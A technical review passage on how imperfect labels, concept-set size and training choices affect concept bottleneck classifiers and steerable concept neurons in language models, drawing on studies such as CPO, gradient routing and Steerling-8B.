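Systematic errors can be even harder to notice. Park and colleagues trained one of their bird classifiers on ChatGPT labels that matched the expert labels only 21.8% of the time. Two lists of random yes-or-no answers would match more often, so the measure probably counts only concepts marked as present. Yet training on these labels lowered species accuracy by only 5.8 points, about a third of the drop caused by flipping 10% of labels at random. The mistakes were the same for every photograph of a species, so the classifier could still use the labels to identify the species.

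### Remedies and what they gain

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* changes how training adjusts the network's weights $w$. Instead of reducing the loss $\mathcal{L}$ only at the current weights, it reduces the worst loss nearby:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon) ,$$

where $\rho$ sets how far away to look. In practice, each step first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. The hope is that a solution that memorises individual wrong labels will be fragile, so that a small change in the weights raises its loss.

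On CUB with 20% flips, this raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy on the susceptible concepts from 66.5% to 70.3%. With 40% flips, species accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%. The method also gained 4.7 points with clean labels, so noise may have little to do with much of the benefit. When the neurons and the final layer trained together, which is closer to how generators train, the average gain on CUB was 0.8 points in species accuracy and 0.3 in concept accuracy.

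In Park and colleagues' other remedy, a person at test time corrects the concepts the classifier is least certain about. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting five random concepts per photograph raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain raised it to 71.2%. Correcting ten raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% when combined with sharpness-aware training. With 40% of labels flipped, that combination reached only 12.4%.

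These corrections fix one prediction without changing the neuron. They would also be impractical in a generator, whose neurons produce new values at every token. Annotators might do more good before training, by rechecking the texts on which a first version of the neuron is least certain. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar but automatic method, which screens a language model's concept labels by their uncertainty, then augments the training set to give under-represented concepts more positive labels. Neither approach is likely to catch errors on "not overpriced" if the labeller makes them confidently every time.

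A third remedy is to replace the concept loss. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CPO, which assumes only that a recorded label is better than the model's own guess. At each step, CPO draws a yes or no from the model's predicted probability for a concept. If the draw differs from the recorded label, training raises the probability of that label; otherwise nothing changes.

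Let $p$ be the probability the model gives the recorded label. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the neuron with a strength proportional to $1-p$. CPO draws a label from the model's prediction and applies that push only when the draw differs from the recorded label. This happens with probability $1-p$, so the average strength of CPO's push is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. Penaloza and colleagues use this to prove that wrong labels distort CPO's updates less than those of cross-entropy.

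The proof is weaker support than it seems, because CPO also makes smaller updates for correct labels. When the model assigns 90% probability to the true answer, a wrong label produces an update nine times as large as a correct one under cross-entropy (0.9 against 0.1) and 81 times as large under CPO (0.81 against 0.01). If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the opposing updates balance when the true answer has a probability of 0.75 under CPO, compared with 0.9 under cross-entropy. CPO therefore makes the neuron's predictions less confident, which may help by reducing the pressure to memorise each label.

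The experiments are more persuasive. Penaloza and colleagues flipped labels at random at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Classifiers trained with CPO lost the least accuracy, though these results are plotted without exact figures. They do give figures for a more realistic error, in which an annotator confuses related concepts, such as brown wings and red wings. In the table, AUC is the chance that a neuron scores a random photograph with its concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

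| Concept groups with an altered label | Species accuracy, cross-entropy (%) | Species accuracy, CPO (%) | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.3 | 80.0 | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 79.6 | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 79.3 | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1 | 78.4 | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2 | 78.0 | 0.652 | 0.695 |

CPO almost stops the fall in species accuracy. It helps the concepts much less: their AUC drops by about 0.26 instead of 0.29. The neurons and final layer of these classifiers were trained together, so the steady species accuracy is probably due to leakage again. CPO also did better when labels were flipped more often where annotators had been less confident. Species accuracy was 79.3% against 73.3%, and AUC was 0.913 against 0.876. For someone who wants neurons that track the concepts they are named after, CPO is a modest improvement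 that adds about 5% to training time.

For text, Tan and colleagues tried to keep ChatGPT's mistakes from counting as much as human labels. During training, their method blends the hidden representations of two texts and blends their labels in the same proportions. For example, if 80% of the blend comes from a review that a person labelled positive for acting and 20% from one that ChatGPT labelled otherwise, the target is 0.8. This should discourage the neuron from fitting any single label exactly. However, if ChatGPT makes the same mistake consistently, it will still pull the targets in the same direction.

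### Wrong examples in steering vectors

No published study appears to vary the error rate of the concept labels used to train a text generator with concept neurons. Park and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to language models, but note that well-defined datasets for testing this don't yet exist. The closest experiments corrupt the data used to build other parts of a language model that are supposed to represent a concept.

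Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, studied *steering vectors*, which researchers compute from a model that has already finished training. The vector $v$ for a trait is the model's average hidden state on responses with the trait minus its average on responses without it. Adding $v$ to the hidden state makes the model show the trait. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples have their labels swapped, the vector should become

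$$v' = (1-2\varepsilon)\,v ,$$

which points the same way but is shorter. At 20% it keeps 60% of its length, and at 40% only 20%.

Anderson and colleagues found much the same in models with three to seven billion parameters, using 800 pairs of responses for each of six traits, such as power-seeking. Swapping labels shortened the vectors but barely changed their direction. Steering was fairly robust at low error rates but got worse for most traits when more than 20% of the labels were wrong. Because the direction is mostly unchanged, a user could largely undo the damage by adding a larger multiple of the vector.

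Systematic errors did change the vectors' direction. When Anderson and colleagues replaced some pairs with examples of a different trait, the vector moved towards that trait, and steering began to induce it. A more robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre, removed most of the effect when the two traits were dissimilar but worked less consistently when they were closely related. This is a serious limitation for concept labels because labellers tend to confuse similar concepts. For example, they are more likely to label a complaint about slow service "overpriced" than to give a recipe that label. The middling relevance ratings of Atlas's labels suggest that such errors are common there too.

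*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a systematic error that arises even when every label is correct. The models had to decide whether one statement contradicted or followed from another. On the contradiction items, success almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment". A vector computed from successes and failures therefore captured a preference for one answer rather than better reasoning. A vector computed by a related method had the same fault, and steering with it cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

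A steering vector is the difference between two averages, so it can't memorise individual wrong labels as a neural network can. Random errors may therefore harm a trained neuron more than these results suggest.

### Training part of a generator on imperfect labels

Gradient routing comes closer to concept neurons because it shapes a generator during training, using labels to decide which parameters may learn from which text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", only one chosen dimension of the hidden state could pass on the correction in most layers. That dimension came to promote "California" most strongly, followed by related words that had no label, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a number to it steered the model towards text about California, though Cloud and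 colleagues show this only through examples.

A very incomplete set of labels was therefore enough to form a broader concept. This can help someone who wants a neuron for "places in the American West" and has labelled only one of them, but it can be a problem for someone who wants a neuron for California alone.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of missing labels. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. Stories labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved parameters. For a quarter of the English stories, the researchers switched off the reserved parameters so the rest of the model learned to work without them. All other stories, including unlabelled Spanish ones, trained the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved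 parameters to zero and tested how much Spanish remained.

When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the parameters not reserved for Spanish saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000. This ratio, about 0.007, stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the labels missing. Smaller models did worse. The unreserved parameters probably learned so little because the labelled stories had already made the reserved ones good at Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish stories mostly adjusted the reserved ones too.

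In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved parameters for biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. A classifier gave each article a single topic, so biology in an article about medicine had no label, just as a passing mention of a concept in a chunk may have none. Setting the reserved parameters to zero removed more knowledge of biology than leaving the biology articles out of training did, even when the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were left out too. But it also harmed the model's knowledge of those other subjects more than leaving out only the biology articles did, so the reserved parameters had probably absorbed some of that knowledge.

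These experiments show where a model stores a subject, not whether a neuron detects or controls it. Spanish is also much easier to tell from English than sarcasm is from sincerity. Shilov and colleagues varied false positives by labelling some English stories as Spanish, but they report results only relative to filtering out the labelled text. That makes it hard to tell how much English the reserved parameters learned.

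The experiments support training concept neurons with only confirmed absences as negatives. Shilov and colleagues in effect used three labels: Spanish, English and unknown. Unlabelled Spanish could train the reserved parameters because nothing penalised them for responding to it. Steerling-8B's published concept loss would prevent this kind of recovery.

Sun and colleagues' news generator would be convenient for testing the effects of wrong labels, since its original labels are reliable enough to serve as a reference. Researchers could flip some labels at random, relabel every business article about a football club as "sport", or remove the labels from short articles. They could then measure detection against the original labels and check whether activating the "sport" neuron makes the model write about share sales. The generator has only four concepts, so testing rare ones would require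 corrupting the labels used to train a small model with an Atlas-style vocabulary.

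## How many concepts, and how broad each one is

Wrong labels harm rare concepts most, and larger concept sets usually contain more rare concepts. Sun and colleagues' news generator has four concepts, while Steerling-8B has 33,732. These sets differ in *size* (the number of concepts) and *granularity* (how broad or narrow each concept is).

An experiment can rarely change the number of concepts without changing their breadth. If someone splits "sport" into forty sports, the news generator goes from four concepts to 43, and the new ones are much narrower. If a concept's breadth is the share of texts that have it, the shares of all $n$ concepts add up to $L$, the average number of concepts per text, so the average breadth is exactly $L/n$. The public Atlas dataset has 16,790 concepts and 14.73 labels per chunk, so its average concept applies to about one chunk in 1,140. Doubling the number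 of concepts without adding labels per chunk would halve that share.

The share is only a rough measure of breadth, because it depends on the corpus. For example, "gradient clipping", a way of keeping a neural network's training steps from becoming too large, would be common in a collection of machine learning papers, even though it is a narrower concept than "machine learning".

### How meaningless concepts can add up

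A classifier's final layer adds up all the concept scores, so each score needs to carry only a little information about the class. Suppose there are two classes, and each score points to the right one 55% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of 101 scores would be right about 84% of the time, and one of 501 scores about 99%. A larger set of concepts can therefore raise accuracy without making any neuron more meaningful.

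Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a related result for neurons that have no meaning at all. An ordinary linear classifier takes the $d$ numbers with which a network represents an image and computes a weighted sum of them, with weights $w$. The theorem concerns what happens when $k$ neurons with random weights come in between and only the final layer is trained. The expected squared difference between the two classifiers' outputs is at most

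$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0 \quad\text{for } k\ge d ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the representation in the direction where it varies most. The random neurons preserve $k$ of the representation's $d$ dimensions. On average, those contain a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the final layer can recover that part exactly. Once there are as many neurons as dimensions, nothing is lost.

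This supports Debole and colleagues' suspicion that a long list of concepts can help a classifier even when the concepts are meaningless. RoBERTa represents a text with 768 numbers, so 208 random neurons would reduce the bound by 27%, and 476 would reduce it by 62%. Sun and colleagues use 208 concepts for film reviews and 476 for DBpedia, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to their classifiers, because they train the backbone along with the concept neurons.

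Srivastava and colleagues propose controlling how many concepts each class can use. Their *number of effective concepts* (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\} ,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ is the weight between class $i$ and concept $j$. At an NEC of 5, the average class depends on five concepts, however many the set contains. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly at that limit. The middle column is for the classifiers of Oikarinen and colleagues, who trained neurons on similarity scores.

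| Images | Backbone | Random neurons | Similarity scores | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

With CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the limit hurts random neurons badly. On ImageNet, they average 39.6% over limits from 5 to 30 but reach only 18.0% at a limit of 5. Less reassuringly, random neurons in the last row beat those trained on similarity scores by 15 points, perhaps because the backbone in that row already separates the species well.

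A low NEC also can't prevent leakage from labels tied to a class, as VLG-CBM's success with random words showed. De Santis and colleagues use a generalised version of NEC, the number of contributing concepts, and warn that this leakage remains.

A list of the top five concepts for a class can leave out others that affect the prediction, unless the classifier is limited to five per class. Srivastava and colleagues took trained bird classifiers and deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 0.12% of predictions in VLG-CBM, which already had an NEC of 5, and between 49% and 98% in three classifiers without that limit. Sun and colleagues also explain predictions by listing the top concepts out of hundreds. They penalise nonzero weights, which should make the lists more complete, and the same deletion test would show how complete they are.

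A generator can limit the number of concepts in use at each position. During mid-training, Madsen and colleagues restricted Steerling-8B to its 32 strongest concept neurons and 128 strongest unsupervised units, so at most 160 units contribute to a token's logit. But the 32 concepts can change at every position, and choosing them from 33,732 can encode about 364 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,281 takes only 17 bits, so in principle the choice of active concepts could encode the next token many times over. The concept loss counteracts this by training the neurons to match their labels. Training a small version on labels shuffled between chunks would show how well the model can perform with meaningless concepts.

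### Choosing the number for an image classifier

Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* that earlier classifiers have used from 32 to 10,000 concepts for the same 200 bird species. In principle, eight yes-or-no concepts would be enough to distinguish the species, since they allow 256 combinations. A set of 512 random words also gives good accuracy.

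Jiang and colleagues let the number emerge from the data. GPT-4o proposes visual features for each class, and a selection step keeps as many concepts as there are classes. The method then trains a classifier on a small sample of images and records which classes each concept supports. It removes a concept in either of two cases:

- The concept supports no class.
- Another concept supports the same classes to nearly the same degree, and contributes more.

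A class needs new concepts if no concept supports it, or if exactly the same concepts support another class. GPT-4o then proposes more, and the cycle repeats until every class has a distinct set. For CIFAR-10, the cycle ended after four rounds with nine concepts for ten classes. Across the datasets, the final number of concepts was close to the number of classes.

With the same number of concepts, the resulting classifiers were about six points more accurate than LaBo, the earlier method that had used 10,000 concepts for birds. They were still half a point more accurate when LaBo had three times as many. However, Jiang and colleagues also gave each concept a separate score for every class, so the gain is only weak evidence about how many concepts to use.

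The comparison of the first and final concept sets is more useful because both have about one concept per class. The interpretability score in the table comes from GPT-4-turbo's answers to multiple-choice questions. In half of them, it must judge whether the concepts supporting a class fit the facts, and in the other half it must identify the class from those concepts.

| Dataset | Accuracy, first set (%) | Accuracy, final set (%) | Interpretability, first set (%) | Interpretability, final set (%) |
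|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 74.6 | 67.9 | 79.3 |
| Flower | 87.5 | 89.5 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| Food | 85.3 | 85.2 | 70.9 | 80.0 |

Choosing better concepts helped even though the number of concepts hardly changed. A fact check had an even larger effect. GPT-4o judged whether each concept could apply to each class, and the classifier blocked concepts from supporting classes they couldn't apply to. Without this check, interpretability on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.3% to 39.6%, while accuracy rose slightly.

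That drop probably exaggerates the value of the fact check, because GPT-4o removes implausible concept-class pairs and a closely related model then grades the rest. The score also doesn't measure whether a neuron detects its concept in a photograph. Like automatic concept correction, the fact check can make explanations look sensible for the class without making them true of the example.

Removing a concept because another supports the same class would work poorly for a text generator. In a collection of business letters and text messages, "formal tone" and "long sentences" might both support "business letter", so the method would delete one, even though a user might want short formal sentences. For a generator, a better test of redundancy would be whether two concepts occur in the same passages.

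### What a large set costs

Every concept neuron adds weights to the model. In Steerling-8B's design, a labelled concept needs $d$ weights to detect it and another $d$ for the vector it adds to the hidden state. There are also three unsupervised units for each labelled concept, stored in a compressed form that needs only $2r$ weights per unit, with $r=256$. For $n$ labelled concepts and $m=3n$ unsupervised units, the concept module has

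$$2nd + 2mr + 2rd$$

weights. Madsen and colleagues used the same 33,732 concepts in every model size, so the module takes up a much larger share of small models.

| Model without concept module (parameters) | Hidden state ($d$) | Concept module (parameters) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 320 | 74 million | 89% |
| 85 million | 768 | 104 million | 55% |
| 400 million | 1,280 | 139 million | 26% |
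| 1.5 billion | 2,304 | 208 million | 12% |
| 5 billion | 3,840 | 313 million | 5% |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 330 million | 4% |

An eight-billion-parameter model has room for more concepts. By this formula, 100,000 labelled concepts would take up about 11% of the model, and a million would need about 9.7 billion weights, more than the rest of the model.

In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues found no measurable gain from increasing the number of unsupervised units from three to five per labelled concept. They did not vary the number of labelled concepts, so their results can't show whether 33,732 is too many or too few.

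In one of their scaling results, the match between concept vectors and concept names improved mainly with the amount of training text and much less with model size. If each vector needs many examples to take on its meaning, a larger set of concepts would not only add weights but might also need more text to reach the same quality, because the same text is spread over more vectors.

### From 80,000 clusters to 33,600 concepts

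Atlas had no classes to guide the number of concepts, so Madsen and colleagues looked for the number of clusters at which the tags in each cluster belonged together well. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 100 clusters, then repeated this with eight larger numbers, up to 100,000. The average cluster size ranged from 140,000 tags down to 140.

They used two standard measures that compare distances within and between clusters. One is the silhouette score, which for a single tag is

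$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} ,$$

where $a$ is the tag's average distance to the other tags in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. It approaches 1 for compact, well-separated clusters. Neither measure could reliably distinguish between similar numbers of clusters, so the choice also relied on Mistral's coherence ratings. These rose with the number of clusters and levelled off at around 40,000 to 80,000. Madsen and colleagues chose 80,000.

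Coherence can show that clusters are too broad, but it is much worse at showing that they are too narrow. A cluster containing only "missing dog" and "missing dogs" is coherent, even if another cluster covers "missing pet". The later merging steps had to repair this by linking each concept to those of its 20 nearest neighbours whose names and descriptions were similar enough, then merging groups of linked concepts.

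| Step | Similarity needed for a link | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial clusters | | 80,000 |
| Remove incoherent clusters | | about 63,000 |
| Name the clusters | | about 62,000 |
| First merge | 0.95 | about 39,000 |
| Two further merges | 0.90, then 0.85 | about 33,600 |

Merging removed nearly half of the named concepts, so the final granularity depends at least as much on these thresholds as on the cluster sweep. Madsen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds from empirical evidence, but they don't compare different thresholds as they did cluster numbers. They stopped when another round would have merged very few concepts. A threshold of 0.80 would presumably have produced fewer, broader concepts, but their results don't show whether the resulting neurons would have been better or worse.

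Merging by similarity can also join concepts that users want to keep apart. If "missing pets" links to "animal shelters" and "animal shelters" links to "animal charities", all three may end up in one group although the first and last are less alike. Merging could also join opposites, because many embedding models handle negation badly. For example, concepts for supporting and opposing the same policy could have very similar descriptions, though the language model that names each merged group might detect the mismatch.

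### What broad and narrow concepts lose

A broad concept has to represent several ideas with one vector. Let $p_i$ be the share of sport articles about sport $i$, and $v_i$ the vector that would best help the model write about it. The single vector closest to all of them, by average squared distance, is

$$K_{\text{sport}}=\sum_i p_i v_i .$$

Suppose there are forty sports and coverage is inversely proportional to popularity rank, so the second most popular sport gets half as many articles as the first. Football, the most popular, then gets a weight of 23%, and the fortieth sport gets 0.6%. Turning up the "sport" neuron would promote words that all sports share, such as "coach", and many words specific to football, but it would barely promote words specific to sailing.

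Forty separate concepts would solve that problem but leave some with few examples. AG News has about 30,000 sport articles for training. Under the same assumption, football would have about 7,000 of them and the least common sport about 175. With 1,000 concepts, such as individual clubs and competitions, the rarest would have about four.

The labels that rare concepts do receive may be as good as any others. When Mistral rated the concepts that chunks inherited from their tags, the average rating was close to 3.5 out of 5 for almost every concept in the library, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The bigger problem is probably that rare concepts have few examples and many missing labels. Madsen and colleagues found in early steering tests that about a third of the concepts never activated, and they link this to rarity.

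### "Gradient clipping" and "machine learning"

Madsen and colleagues want a library to contain both broad themes, such as "machine learning", and narrow topics, such as gradient clipping for recurrent networks. A passage about gradient clipping is an example of both concepts, and what each neuron learns depends on whether the passage gets both labels.

If a passage about gradient clipping is labelled "gradient clipping" but not "machine learning", Steerling-8B's published concept loss counts "machine learning" as absent. The "machine learning" neuron then learns to stay off for gradient clipping, and for any other machine learning topic that gets only its narrow label. In the extreme case, it would respond only to general introductions to the field.

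With both labels, each neuron detects the concept its label names, but the vocabulary of gradient clipping is split between their vectors. Other passages about machine learning determine the broad vector, so the narrow vector only has to add what distinguishes gradient clipping from the rest of the field, perhaps by promoting words such as "norm" and "threshold". A user who turned up "gradient clipping" alone might get those words with less about machine learning in general.

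Atlas probably produces a mixture of the two cases. Its instructions call for tags from broad to narrow, so many passages should get both labels, but the annotator's limit on labels per chunk could exclude either one. Adding the broad label whenever a narrower one applies would be more consistent, but it requires knowing which concepts contain which. Madsen and colleagues have sorted the library's concepts into about 2,600 categories from the Library of Congress classification, but each category holds 13 concepts on average, and the classification doesn't rank concepts within a category.

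The rule would also require a loss that allows overlap, unlike the one that trains Sun and colleagues' generator.

### Two names for one idea

Near-synonyms that survive merging cause a different problem. Imagine that a library has both "missing pets" and "lost animals", and that a relevant passage gets one label or the other, each half the time. Neither neuron can predict which, so both settle at an activation of about 0.5, even for a passage that is plainly about a lost dog. (This ignores the step that combines activations across a chunk.)

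Let $v$ be the vector that the output layer needs for such passages, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ the vectors of the two concepts. When the model uses its own activations, training requires only that

$$0.5K_A+0.5K_B=v .$$

Both vectors could equal $v$, or $K_A$ could be $2v$ and $K_B$ zero. The generated text would be the same, but an explanation would credit both concepts equally in the first case and only "missing pets" in the second.

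Teacher forcing resolves this because the output layer then receives only the labelled concept, at full strength, so each vector has to equal $v$ by itself. Once training stops using the labels, as in Steerling-8B's mid-training, it again constrains only the sum of the two vectors, and they could diverge. Even if they don't, switching off "missing pets" removes only half of the effect.

Giving both labels to every relevant passage would fix detection but worsen the division of credit between the two neurons. Both would activate fully, and training would require only that $K_A+K_B=v$, with or without teacher forcing. Passages will probably get both labels when a language model judges each concept separately, or when both names have about the same similarity score. Atlas's tags are more likely to produce a single label, because each distinct tag leads to one concept.

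The choice between synonymous labels may also follow a pattern. If news reports tend to be labeled "missing pets" and forum posts "lost animals", the neurons will learn a difference in style that neither label describes. Merging the two concepts avoids all of these problems but risks losing a distinction that someone cares about.

### The missing comparison

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the size or breadth of the concept set while keeping the rest of the text generator the same. Sun and colleagues use concept sets of different sizes, but for each dataset they use only one set for the generator and one for the classifier.

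The closest evidence on breadth comes from research on steering vectors. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using language models with one to four billion parameters. Steering succeeded much less often for low-level concepts, such as emoji use and punctuation style, than for more abstract ones. Moderately abstract concepts did slightly better than the most abstract. This evidence is indirect because the vectors were added after the models were trained, and because low-level concepts aren't necessarily narrow, since nearly every text has punctuation.

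There is also some evidence that a generator can express narrow ideas without a neuron for each. Castillo and colleagues combined units in MANCELLE, which has 844, to steer it towards concepts it had not seen in training. They took the concepts from a benchmark whose descriptions include "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". A moderate number of reusable concepts might therefore express some of the ideas that a much larger set would cover, though the user would have to find the right combination.

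Researchers could use Atlas's merging steps to run a direct test. They could train the same model on the same text with the 62,000 concepts from before merging, the final 33,600, and a further merged set of perhaps 5,000. A chunk would have a merged concept if it had any of the original concepts combined to form that concept, so the underlying labels would stay the same. A model with 1.5 billion parameters would be large enough to keep the module for the 33,600-concept set to 12% of the total, and extra unsupervised units could make the modules for the smaller sets equally large.

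Merging concepts with similar meanings would change both the number of concepts and their breadth. To change only the number, researchers could delete half of the concepts at random, which keeps the breadth of the rest the same but leaves some subjects without a concept. Merging concepts at random, in groups of the same sizes as the groups of similar concepts, would test whether any benefit of merging comes from similar meanings or just from having fewer neurons with more examples each.

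The comparison should test all versions on the same questions, such as whether people agree that a passage is about machine learning. Otherwise, a set of broad concepts could score higher just because broad questions are easier. For the larger sets, the strongest activation among the relevant narrow neurons could serve as the answer.

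## Whether a well-labelled neuron controls the text

Accurate labels and a sensible concept set can produce a neuron that detects its concept well. But the neuron can steer the text only if the rest of the model depends on it, which labels alone don't ensure.

### The same labels with and without control

The clearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained two versions of their text generator on the same class labels, one with and one without the adversarial training that removes concept information from the unsupervised channel. They scored steering as described earlier, holding the target neuron at 100 and using a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier to judge samples of 100 tokens. The last column shows the average score if the neurons had no effect.

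| Dataset | Detection with adversarial training (%) | Detection without (%) | Steerability with | Steerability without | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 96.38 | 96.76 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Yelp Polarity | 98.55 | 98.30 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AG News | 94.39 | 94.18 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| DBpedia | 99.24 | 99.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Leaving out the adversarial training changed detection by less than half a point on every dataset but lowered steerability by 0.25 to 0.55. On DBpedia, the neurons still identified the right class more than 99% of the time, but turning up the neuron for a class produced text of that class only about a fifth of the time.

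Sun and colleagues say that steerability without adversarial training is close to that of random generation. That is fair for SST2 but too harsh for AG News, where the score is twice what chance would give. If $s$ is the score and $c$ is the score expected by chance, $(s-c)/(1-c)$ rescales the score so that 0 means no control and 1 means perfect control. The rescaled scores for the four datasets are 0.14, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.15 without adversarial training, and 0.64, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.74 with it.

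The extra control may make the text less fluent. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model, here the original Llama3-8B, predicts the generated text. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, although repetitive text can also score low. Adversarial training raised perplexity from 59 to 116 on SST2 but by less than three points on the other datasets. Even 116 is well below the roughly 500 that Sun and colleagues say perplexity can reach when a sentence lacks fluency.

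The steering test is also easy. The model writes without a prompt, with one neuron set to a very high value and the rest off. The test doesn't measure the finer control a user would need to get slightly more business news in the middle of a sports report.

### Steering Steerling-8B after pretraining

Detection also seems good in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports an AUC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in held-out text, but steering has been harder.

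Madsen and colleagues steer by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state, instead of setting its neuron directly. They scale the vector $K_c$ to length one, which gives a direction $e_c$, and add a multiple of it at every masked position and at every layer $l$ from a chosen layer onward:

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c , \qquad \gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, e_c^\top W_y} .$$

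The same strength $\gamma$ would affect the output more for some concepts than for others. The second formula corrects for this by making the largest direct effect on any token's logit equal to a fixed target $\tau$.

The test covered 72 randomly chosen concepts after pretraining. The steered model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for the quality of the writing. A comparison condition put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of steering. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

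| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering put the concept into the text somewhat more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse writing. Most of that gap arose because prompting improved the writing considerably, while steering lowered quality by only 0.14 compared with no steering. A user of this version would have done better prompting for the concept.

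The neurons for about a third of the concepts stayed near zero however strong the added vector was. Madsen and colleagues associate this with rarity but attribute it to the training procedure, which had never exposed the model to added vectors.

Bad or scarce labels could also have contributed, but failed steering is weak evidence of a labelling problem. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports that concepts that seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how a method extracts their features. Comparing the number and accuracy of labels for the silent concepts with those for the others would help show whether the labels contributed.

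The test is also weaker evidence about the neurons than it seems. The three parts of Steerling-8B's hidden state always add up to the whole, so an added vector can reach the output layer even if the concept's neuron stays off. A high score therefore shows that the vector works, but the neuron may have contributed little. Setting the neuron itself, as Sun and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

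### Training the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues addressed the problem with the four steering phases of mid-training, which used labels for individual tokens. At the masked positions $\mathcal{I}$ labelled with concept $c$, where they added the concept's vector, they trained the model with two extra losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{I}}\log k_{c,t} , \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{I}}\log P_t(\mathcal{T}_c) .$$

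The *respond loss* trains the neuron's activation $k_{c,t}$ towards 1 when the vector is present. An active neuron can still promote unrelated tokens, so Madsen and colleagues added the *express loss*, which trains the model to choose words typical of the concept. $\mathcal{T}_c$ is the set of tokens with the highest lift, meaning those most over-represented in chunks labelled with the concept, and $P_t(\mathcal{T}_c)$ is the total probability the model gives them at position $t$.

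Labelling errors can also enter through the express loss. If many of the chunks labelled "overpriced" came from reviews containing "not overpriced", words such as "bargain" could end up in $\mathcal{T}_c$, and the model would learn to use them when steered towards "overpriced". The loss also depends only on the total probability of the set, so a model could reduce it by repeating one typical word. The ordinary token loss, which stays on during these phases, discourages such repetition.

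Madsen and colleagues measured the effect of the steering phases by running a shorter mid-training of 10 billion tokens with and without them. The final mid-training used 150 billion tokens and a different mixture of data.

| Version | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short mid-training, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
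| Short mid-training with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Most of the gain in the concept score came from mid-training without any steering phases. The phases added only 0.036, which may be noise, but raised quality by 0.15, so they seem to have helped the model write coherently under steering more than they helped it express the concept. They had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 37.0% to 38.4%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.1% to 41.5%.

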